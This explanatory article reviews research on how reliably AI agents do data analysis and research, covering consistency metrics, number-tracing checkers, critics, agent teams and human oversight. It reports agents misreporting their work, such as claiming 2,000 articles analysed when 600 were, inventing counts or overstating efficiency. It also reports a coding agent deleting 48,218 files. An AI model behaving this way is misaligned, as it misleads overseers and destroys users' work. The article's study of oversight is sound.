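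Repeating a task also helps to show why an agent fails. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats consistent failure on a task as a sign of missing ability, and mixed results as a sign of unreliability. On tasks with mixed results, the model varied more from run to run in how closely it followed the usual route to a solution. A better model may be necessary for the tasks it always fails, but the model can already solve the others and needs to do so consistently.

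### Reliability over successive releases

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

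Their reliability score combines several qualities. One is whether repeated runs have the same outcome. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36 for consistency. Agents that always solve it and agents that never solve it both score 1. If a new model succeeds in half of its attempts at a task that its predecessor always failed, the consistency score falls from 1 to 0, although users get more correct answers. Agents can therefore become more useful even if their consistency scores improve slowly.

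Other parts of the score don't have this problem. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents how confident they were. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that always claims to be 80% sure and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but the user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

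A more practical measure, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls repeated-run success, counts only the tasks that an agent solves in every run. Over five runs, an agent that always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two would score 80%. An agent with an independent 80% chance of solving each task in each run would score only about 33%, although its average success rate is the same.

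Newer models have clearly become more consistent at solving tasks. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Fable 5 solved 57.8% of a set of business tasks in all five runs, compared with 50.1% for Opus 4.8 and about 46% to 48% for the GPT-5.5 family. Fable 5 still failed at least once on 42% of the tasks.

Variation between runs also makes it harder to measure progress. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that develops software for building websites, reported that Opus 4.8 completed 50 of 63 coding runs and Opus 5 completed 58. In a later test, Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but fewer in the official run, which the project attributed to bad luck. Each model attempted each task only three times, so a gap of a few points between two releases may be chance.

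## Can tests, self-review or a second agent catch the failures?

An automatic check compares an agent's work with evidence, such as a log or a file count. It misses a mistake if the evidence contains the same mistake or is irrelevant to the claim being checked.

Suppose an agent has to analyse a folder of 2,000 news articles, but its code cuts the text short. The log records 2,000 files found but only 600 articles analysed. The report states that the agent analysed all 2,000 and that 41.3% of them had a negative tone.

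| Check | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| Count the rows | Catches the error if the test compares the results with the folder |
| Check the range of values | Passes, because all 600 scores lie between −1 and +1 |
| Rerun the code | Passes, because the code produces the same 600 scores |
| Search the log for each number | Passes, because the log contains both 2,000 and 41.3% |
| Have the same model review its work | Catches the error only if the model goes back to the log or the files |
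| Have a second model review the work | Catches the error only if that model can open the log or the files |

### Tests inside the program

A test for the missing articles takes one line:

`assert len(results) == len(article_files)`

The test works because the list of files comes from the folder. If the agent had compared the results with `loaded_articles` instead, both sides would have equaled 600 and the test would have passed.

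*Fail Loudly*, the study that counted silent errors by the agent DS-STAR, also introduces RADAR, a system built to prevent them. An agent using RADAR has to declare the inputs and settings of each operation, and RADAR compares them with what it has recorded about the data. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR lists every value in the column before rejecting the filter, because a preview of a few rows could miss "United States" even if the column contained it.

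One task required putting two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the program paired each row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same join before it ran.

Using the same language model on 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. RADAR made 377 without its checks, and 409 with the checks but without its tools for exploring the files beforehand. The checks therefore seem to help only when the system has enough information about the data.

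RADAR reduced mistakes in transforming the data, such as bad joins, from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but it reduced mistakes in selecting the data only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Losing 1,400 articles would be a selection mistake. That loss is easy to test for because the user asked for the whole folder, but in most tasks, deciding which rows belong in the analysis requires interpreting the question, and RADAR leaves that to the model.

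### Rerunning the code

Running every script again in an empty folder exposes results that no script produced. For example, no script's output would have matched the invented count of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci. But a rerun can't expose the 1,400 missing articles, because the code cuts the text at the same place and gets 41.3% again. That match might even make the report look more trustworthy.

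*Beyond the Text* (2026) describes an auditing system that both reads and runs the code, and labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. Separate labels are useful because a script may fail to run for reasons that don't make the reported number false, such as a dataset that is no longer available. In the example, reading the code could reveal the cut-off that the rerun repeats.

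Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that when the whole agent is rerun, the model may make different choices, which the log doesn't capture. A different answer therefore doesn't show which run was right, and matching answers can both be wrong, as in the medical study.

### Matching each number to an output

Another check searches the agent's files for every number in the report. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond fabrication*, using papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

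A simple search missed 87% to 95% of such misattributed numbers in this sample. It would also miss the claim about 2,000 articles, because the log contains 2,000 as the number of files found.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the report and *E* is the set of words that label a matching value in the files, the score is

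*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Suppose the report gives the "mean sentiment" for a "minister", and the label in the file contains these three words plus "results". The label's four words include all three from the report, so the score is 3/(√4 × √3) ≈ 0.87.

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, called decoys, because a file full of similar numbers could produce a match by chance. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original number if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy.

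This method can still certify a wrong number with a similar label. If the agent had reported the standard deviation as the mean, the label might contain "deviation" instead of "mean". The score would be 2/(√5 × √3) ≈ 0.52, well above the threshold, and the decoys would probably match nothing.

Such mistakes were uncommon. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%), but it certified only 23% of all the claims. The annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another, so a harness that blocked every uncertified number would block more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

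The checker also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, index numbers or years, so it would never check the claim about 2,000 articles. It might well pass the 41.3%, because that is the share of negative articles in the output, even though the output covers only 600 of the 2,000 articles.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

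The agent can also record its sources while it writes. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that tags each sentence containing a number with a line in the experiment log. A program then checks whether the number in the sentence is within 5% of the number in the log. Of 639 numbers checked, 627 passed (98.1%). The check can still pass wrong numbers, because a reported accuracy of 90% would match a logged 86%, and because the agent chooses which line to cite. If it tagged the claim about the 2,000 articles with the line about files found, the claim would pass.

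To prevent this, the record has to include what the number measures. For each number in a financial agent's report, *NumTrace* (2026) records what the report says the number describes, such as the company, period and unit, and what the number describes in the source. It also finds the first logged stage that disagrees with the correct answer. A similar record for the news analysis would distinguish "files found" from "articles analysed" and point to the loading step. But *NumTrace* relies on a benchmark's reference answers, which ordinary users don't have.

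### Asking the agent to review its own work

Agents often leave in serious flaws they find in their own papers, and in the medical study the agent ran diagnostics only when the researchers told it to. A review at the end may also come too late. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, measured how much a final review adds in data preparation, which turns raw files into clean tables.

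One benchmark covers ten datasets with hidden problems, such as incomplete coverage and mixed units. It scores whether the agent produces correct data and, separately, whether it warns the user about the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 74% of the warnings it should have in an ordinary loop, and 90% in a harness that made it plan first, then do the work, verify the answer and correct any faults. Its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

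Almost none of this gain came from the review.

| Source of the change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a harmless formatting mistake | +0.087 |
| Verifying the answer and trying again | +0.011 |
| Tasks that went worse | −0.019 |

The verification step was weak partly because the model reread its answer and checked the file format without testing the data. Rereading "2,000 articles" and confirming that the table has the right columns can't show whether the model read every file. If it had planned how to confirm this before starting, it might have written code to count the files it read.

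These results come from a small model, and two weaker models didn't benefit. The benchmark also detected warnings by searching for keywords, so an agent could get credit for mentioning a problem without understanding it. Even so, the results suggest that an instruction to look for hazards helps more at the start than at the end.

### A reviewer who sees only the report

A second model that doesn't share the first one's context helps little if it reads only the finished report. The sentence "we analysed 2,000 articles" looks the same whether or not it's true. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) makes this point about automated reviewers of research papers. A reviewer with only the paper couldn't tell if an agent had invented all of its ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes.

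*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured the effect of access. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of machine-written research projects, half of which had a known flaw, such as testing a model on its own training data.

| What the reviewer received | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

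With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Access to the logs and code helped a lot, but the reviewer still raised many false alarms, which would matter more if fewer projects had the flaw. If 100 of 1,000 projects had it, the reviewer would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. But the researchers also found a real case much like that of the 600 articles. In one run, an agent slightly exceeded the best accuracy that the noisy test data should have allowed. Its code had used only part of the test data, which the agent didn't mention in its paper.

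Verdicts also depend on the judge. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra judged whether each paper was an honest account of the work. Only 21 of 135 papers passed, and 11 of those came from an agent that also ran on GPT-6 Astra. On a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did. Both judges ranked the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-model developers in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism. Still, a pass rate from either judge is hard to interpret on its own.

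### A reviewer who accepts the plan

A reviewer with every file can still miss an error if it judges the work by the agent's own plan. Rasheed and colleagues describe a task that required a research system called The AI Scientist to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation, so it failed the task. The system's paper still claimed improved efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer that checks only whether the results fit the methods would find no contradiction, because both are about accuracy.

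The same thing could happen with the news articles. If the plan was to "analyse all loaded articles" and the agent loaded 600 and analysed 600, its work matches the plan. A reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the work with the user's original request. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewing agents often also share the writer's evidence, so they confirm that a paper is consistent without noticing that it answers the wrong question.

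One proposed standard for checking reports claim by claim would measure how many claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort checking takes. Effort matters because a report with 60 linked numbers would take ten hours to check at ten minutes per number.

### Critics that inspect the data

A critic can judge each step as the agent works, instead of waiting for the report. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested general-purpose models that score the steps of a run and found that they couldn't detect silent errors in data analysis. The models also had trouble with mistakes that an agent can easily correct, such as guessing the wrong column name. Critics that could interact with the data verified the steps better. In the news example, such a critic could count the files and the loaded articles itself.

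But a critic can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested this by interrupting 1,864 runs at every step before the last. They tried four kinds of help:

- The agent's own model reflected on its progress.
- A critic checked the work in a copy of the environment, restored to that step.
- A stronger model wrote the next action.
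- An adviser used notes on common failures to suggest what to do.

The agents then continued to the end, which gave about 82,000 alternative outcomes.

On a set of tasks with simulated phone and computer apps, all four kinds of help lowered the scores of runs that had originally succeeded. Interrupting the agent at a random step turned up to 14% of one model's successes into failures, and up to 32% of the other's. Part of this loss is due to chance, because the agent may fail a second attempt even without an interruption.

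Suppose 70% of runs would succeed without review. If a reviewer fixes 30% of the failures but breaks 14% of the successes, the success rate falls slightly, to 69.2% (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.30).

Li and colleagues got better results by training a monitor to decide when to interrupt, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb. This raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across 12 settings. The advice based on common failures worked best, ahead of the critic with its own copy of the environment, so access to the live task isn't enough by itself. Interrupting at steps a judge rated as right helped more than interrupting at steps it rated as wrong, so the best time to step in isn't necessarily after a mistake.

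These agents used apps, did simulated household tasks and shopped online. The results may not apply to data analysis, where a critic that only counts rows and reports mismatches would interrupt few good runs.

### Is a team sturdier than one agent?

Several agents can divide a job and check each other's results, but they can lose information at every handover. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate verification. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, and 44.2% of the failures came from problems such as misunderstanding the task or dividing it badly. A checking agent with the same misunderstanding would approve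 the result.

The systems in that study are now old, but later work describes similar failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and have private information. The failures it lists include accepting another agent's confirmation without checking it and detecting a problem without acting on it.

Whether a team helps depends mainly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30%, a team would score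 about 54% in the best case and 9% in the worst.

A team's structure also affects how errors spread. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system combined their outputs without checking them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first. Suppose ten agents each receive 200 of the 2,000 articles and one loads none of them. If no agent checks the parts before they are combined, the final average covers only 1,800 articles but looks normal.

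The teams also helped little or did harm on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. Newer models pass that level on many tasks. But the threshold is a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues could explain only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Discussion between agents can make the answer worse. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

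### When nobody is responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why a team of agents can behave less safely than one agent running the same model. In the main test, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

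These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average cost per patient to $1,445.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, each programmer writing one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance alone therefore doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

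In some teams, the programmers reviewed each other's work, and in others the manager or dedicated reviewers did. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but wasn't reliable either.

Two other changes worked better. One was to name a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The other was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. Each change gave uneven results on its own, and combining them was the most reliable.

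To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage remained after accounting for these behaviours. The table gives the results for the sepsis task, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
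|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility, in which agents stay within their assigned tasks and each leaves the safety of the whole system to someone else. The specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts, but it didn't lead to more testing.

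This analysis shows a correlation, which was weaker for the news recommender. All the models came from Anthropic. The tasks also measured how teams balanced conflicting goals, whereas losing 1,400 articles is simply a mistake.

Still, the same division of labour could hide the missing articles. One agent loads the files, another scores every article it receives, and a third copies "2,000" from the request into the report. The second and third follow their instructions, but no one compares the number of files in the folder with the number of results. A lead could be given that job, along with permission to fix the loading script. The specification could require one result for every file in the folder, which a programmer can turn into the one-line row count test.

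## What does human oversight add, and what does it miss?

Human oversight means a person approves the plan, inspects intermediate steps or checks the results, and can change them. A person may know things that no automatic check can find in the files, such as what the user meant by "bias". But people get tired, trust neat reports and run out of time, so the benefit depends on what they look at and when.

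A person can step in at five main points.

| Point in the run | Failure it addresses | What the person can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The agent answers an easier question than the one asked | A better method that nobody suggested |
| Inspecting intermediate results | Lost rows and other errors that later steps would inherit | Wrong values that look normal |
| Reviewing the code | The program departs from the plan | One wrong character in hundreds of lines |
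| Judging the interpretation | The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | Invented numbers, unless the person opens the files |
| Authorising irreversible actions | The agent deletes or overwrites files | Damage that the request for approval doesn't mention |

The safeguards proposed in the medical study mostly concern the plan, the code and the row counts. VIDEE, the system that Lee and colleagues built after their experiment with news articles, lets people control the plan, the individual steps and the evaluation.

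### Steering the plan in VIDEE

The user describes a goal and a dataset in ordinary language. VIDEE then searches for a plan using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible steps and concentrates on the promising branches. In each round, it picks a step in the tree and has a language model propose two possible next steps. Three other models rate each proposal from 1 to 5 on whether it can run as a single step, whether it follows logically from the previous one, and how much it contributes to the goal. VIDEE averages the ratings and passes the result back up the branch, so the value of an early step also depends on the steps that follow it.

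Every path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a complete plan. If its steps have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the plan's value is their geometric mean:

*V* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Ranking plans by the geometric mean of their step scores penalises plans with a weak step. A plan whose steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so it ranks below a plan whose three steps all score 0.6.

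VIDEE can grow the tree from the best-scoring step or use a rule called UCT, which also gives neglected steps a chance. In its usual form, UCT picks the step with the highest value of

*v* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *v* is the step's average score, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has tried the step before it, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors less-tried steps. With *c* = 0.5 and *N* = 10, a step that averages 0.7 over nine tries gets a value of 0.95, and one that scores 0.6 on its only try gets 1.36, so the search tries the second one again.

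The user can watch the tree grow and choose the next branch, delete a step, add one or change a score. If the user explains a changed score, the rating models receive the explanation as an example for later rounds. A full tree has about 80 steps, takes up to seven minutes to build and costs about 20 cents, at half a cent per round.

Once the user has picked a path, VIDEE turns it into a pipeline of steps drawn from a fixed list of established text-analysis tasks. The user runs the steps one at a time and can inspect each output, change the settings and rerun the step. To evaluate a step, the user writes a criterion, such as whether the summaries are short enough, and a language model applies it to every item. VIDEE also suggests three criteria for each step that produces text. It can't evaluate other steps, such as grouping similar documents, in this way.

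### Testing VIDEE

Lee and colleagues ran two quantitative experiments on VIDEE, but nobody supervised the system in either of them.

In the planning experiment, VIDEE worked on two text analyses with pipelines already published by other researchers. One identified concepts in research paper abstracts, and the other identified what people wanted from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. VIDEE made five plans for each. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each plan with the published one, without knowing which was which, and preferred VIDEE's in 6 of the 10 comparisons. Lee and colleagues conclude that VIDEE's plans were about as good as experts' plans. That may be true, but the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate runs from 26% to 88%, and o3-mini judged the plans without seeing any results from them.

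In the execution experiment, the plan was a published five-step pipeline designed by people. VIDEE filled in the prompts and settings and ran the pipeline ten times on 210 Wikipedia articles with known topics. It found 83% of the topics, compared with about 53% for both BERTopic and GPT-4o. A well-designed pipeline evidently helps, but the experiment doesn't show how VIDEE compares with a coding agent such as Claude Code on the same task.

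The user study is the only test that involved oversight. Six graduate students used VIDEE to find concepts in 100 abstracts about human-computer interaction, a field none of them knew. Two had no experience with text analysis, two had some and two were experts. After a 30-minute introduction, they chose a plan, then ran a pipeline in which the researchers had planted errors typical of VIDEE.

All six finished in the expected time. Many of them looked for errors by comparing what should go into each step with what should come out. For example, a step that names eight groups of documents should produce eight names, so 100 names would suggest that the step had labelled each document instead of each group. This is encouraging, because Lee and colleagues had described such mistakes as hard to detect.

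But the participants knew the pipeline contained errors and had instructions to find them. A user who expects the pipeline to work would probably look less carefully. Lee and colleagues also don't report how many of the planted errors each person found, and no group did the same task with an ordinary coding agent.

Most participants in the VIDEE study preferred to complete the best-scoring plan first and explore alternatives later, if at all. This saves effort, but it could lead a person to settle on one method too soon, as agents do. Both experts wanted to compare several plans by their results, which the system didn't allow.

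### Three decisions in 280 research runs

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether a few human decisions make an agent's research more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced social science studies from four datasets, which were three modern surveys or health records and a population register from imperial China. In half of the 200 main runs, the model worked through every stage without a human decision. In the other half, tested programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish.

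Three experts then graded the studies. They found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. The gap was largest for the Chinese population register (88% unsupervised, 16% supervised), which the model probably had the least information about. Invented references and facts were the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and 3 supervised ones.

In one supervised run, a model studied whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had reduced inflammation. It compared rural residents, who could get the insurance, with urban residents, who couldn't. This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. A statistical test showed that their trends had already differed before the scheme began. The model played this problem down in early drafts and acknowledged it in later ones, but no revision could fix it. The human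 supervisor refused to approve the study.

Zhu and colleagues count such a refusal as a success, because the flawed study went no further. Only 16 of the 100 supervised runs counted as failures, although the argument for cause and effect wasn't credible in 35. At least 19 weak runs therefore didn't count as failures, probably mostly because a person had stopped them. Stopping a bad study is valuable, but a user who needed an answer still doesn't have one. The share of runs with a credible argument, a stricter measure, roughly doubled from 31% to 65%.

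The supervised runs also had two things the others lacked, human decisions and tested data programs. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs, 20 in each condition.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tested data programs | 4 of 20 failed (20%) | 7 of 20 failed (35%) |
| Data code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed (45%) | 14 of 20 failed (70%) |

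The tested programs seem to have mattered more than human attention, despite the paper's title. In the column totals, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test). In the row totals, 11 of 40 failed with the tested programs and 23 of 40 without them, a difference that chance is much less likely to produce (*p* is about 0.01).

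Human decisions reduced failures by 25 percentage points when the model wrote the data code, but by only 15 points when tested programs did the work. This difference suggests the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues tentatively report, which is that the two safeguards strengthen each other. The safeguards may partly prevent the same failures, though 20 runs per condition are too few to be sure.

The researchers didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or whether other people would have made the same decisions. The graders weren't told which runs had human supervision, but a record that ended with a person refusing to publish would have shown that the run was supervised.

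### People and agents in a competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in October 2025. Eighty people in 29 teams worked on up to 17 prediction problems in six fields, such as forecasting which patients would return to hospital and detecting insurance fraud. The teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same problems to agents working alone.

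The score on each problem depends on rank:

*q* = (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of teams that submitted a solution and *r* is the team's rank. A team ranked fifth out of 20 scores 0.80, and a team that skips the problem scores 0. The overall score is the average across the six fields.

The best team scored 0.860. The best agent, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, scored 0.510, and Claude Code scored 0.458. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition can't show that they outperform people alone, because no team had to work without AI.

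The comparison with agents also favoured the teams, who had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem, while each agent had ten minutes per problem. The researchers had also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly.

Human involvement did not guarantee a good score either. Claude Code would have come tenth, ahead of 20 of the 29 teams, and the median team scored only 0.156. Skipped problems probably explain much of the low scoring. A team that scored 0.80 in three fields and skipped the other three would get 0.40 overall.

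The teams' reports give a better idea of what people contributed. In the health problems, some teams compared patients' vital signs with the medically normal ranges, which the data didn't contain. Several teams found that elaborate methods suggested by the AI lowered their scores, so they rejected them. Others chose a model that scored slightly worse on their own checks because they suspected that the better-scoring one had learned quirks of the data that wouldn't recur. These are the teams' own accounts of their success, so they may overstate people's contribution.

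### Finding errors in published studies

Only one of these comparisons included people working without AI, and those people were best at detecting serious errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and data, and suggest further tests. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead.

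| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found less than half as many major errors as teams without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. The ChatGPT teams found a somewhat higher number of minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

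The experiment doesn't show why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. In later interviews, members of these teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files. Perhaps people who do these jobs themselves see more of the code and notice when a variable looks odd. The advantage of working without AI was strongest among teams using the statistics program Stata, so it may not apply to all teams.

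The results for teams led by ChatGPT are badly out of date. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and these teams weren't allowed to read the study, code or data. They had to pass everything through a chat window. A current agent can open the files and run the code. The gap between teams with and without ChatGPT may matter more today, because it concerns how people behave when they have help. A better assistant could close that gap by finding the errors itself, or widen it by making people less attentive.

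Brodeur and colleagues note that in earlier research, people working with AI often did no better than the AI alone, because they trusted it too much or too little. A human reviewer, like an automatic critic, can also spoil good work, and this matters more as agents improve. For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones would raise an older model's accuracy from 50% to 65% but lower a newer one's from 90% to 85%.

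### Polished reports and routine approval

Beginners have the most to gain from an agent but are the least able to tell when its report is wrong. Lee and colleagues found the invented name counts in the news experiment especially misleading because the report was easy to read and looked professional. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a related "illusion of understanding", in which researchers feel they understand more than they do because AI has supplied the methods, code and interpretation within minutes.

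Showing the steps doesn't always solve this problem. Participants in the VIDEE study trusted its results more than those of systems such as ChatGPT. One of the two beginners said that "because it has some step-by-step process, it looks more convincing". Visible steps make errors easier to find, but only for someone who examines them, since a pipeline with a wrong step looks as orderly as a correct one.

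The participants also rarely corrected the scores that VIDEE's models gave to possible plans. Lee and colleagues interpret this favourably, as a sign that the participants saw themselves as managers and the models as consultants whose advice they could ignore. But the researchers hadn't tested how well the scores matched human judgement, so the participants had little reason to rely on them.

Frequent requests for approval create a similar risk. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in a week and one of those requests is dangerous. The user learns from the other 199 that clicking "yes" is safe. If they still read one request in five, they have a 20% chance of reading the dangerous one. If the harness required approval only for deletions and changes outside the project folder, the user might get four requests that week and could read them all.

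### The loss of 48,000 files

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well, but the agent then had to rebuild a testing environment.

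The testing environment contained junctions, which are Windows folders that only point to another location. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so when the cleanup reached one, it followed the link and deleted the live files at the other end. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* cites the developer's count of 48,218 deleted files and adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, and there was no remote backup.

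A simple request for approval might not have prevented this, because "Delete the old testing environment?" sounds harmless and a sensible person would probably have said yes. Reading the script would have helped only someone who knew how it would handle junctions. A more useful request would have listed what the script was about to delete. A person who expected to remove a few hundred test files would surely have stopped on seeing 48,218, especially if the list included folders outside the testing environment.

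A backup on another computer would have protected the files whether or not anyone noticed the mistake. It is best to have both a backup and human oversight, because a backup can't undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

### The cost of checking

Thorough checking can take nearly as long as the work it replaces. Suppose an analysis would take a person eight hours. Giving the job to an agent takes half an hour, and checking every line of code and every number takes six hours. If 30% of runs then need four hours of repairs, that adds an average of 1.2 hours. The average total is 7.7 hours, so using the agent saves 18 minutes.

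The same imbalance exists on a larger scale in research. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing a single economics study costs about $365 on average, and that the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on checking data and code. Each of Zhu and colleagues' runs cost between $0.80 and $1.50 in model use and took less than half an hour. Published studies are usually more complicated than these runs, but the cost of checking work still isn't falling as fast as the cost of producing it.

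In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) call this a verification bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

*The Socratic PAUSE* uses the term "verification debt" for checks that people have put off while others already rely on the result. If an analyst uses an unchecked table in five reports and someone later finds a mistake in it, all five need correcting.

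Kubota and colleagues built a system that does some of the checking. It reads a published study, writes code to repeat the analysis and compares the output with the published tables. If the match scores below 95 out of 100, it revises the code and tries again. This could make it much easier to discover that a paper leaves out an essential detail. But a system that keeps revising until it matches a published number may get there for the wrong reason, as the agent did with the alloy data, so someone would still have to review its changes.

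### Saving attention for a few decisions

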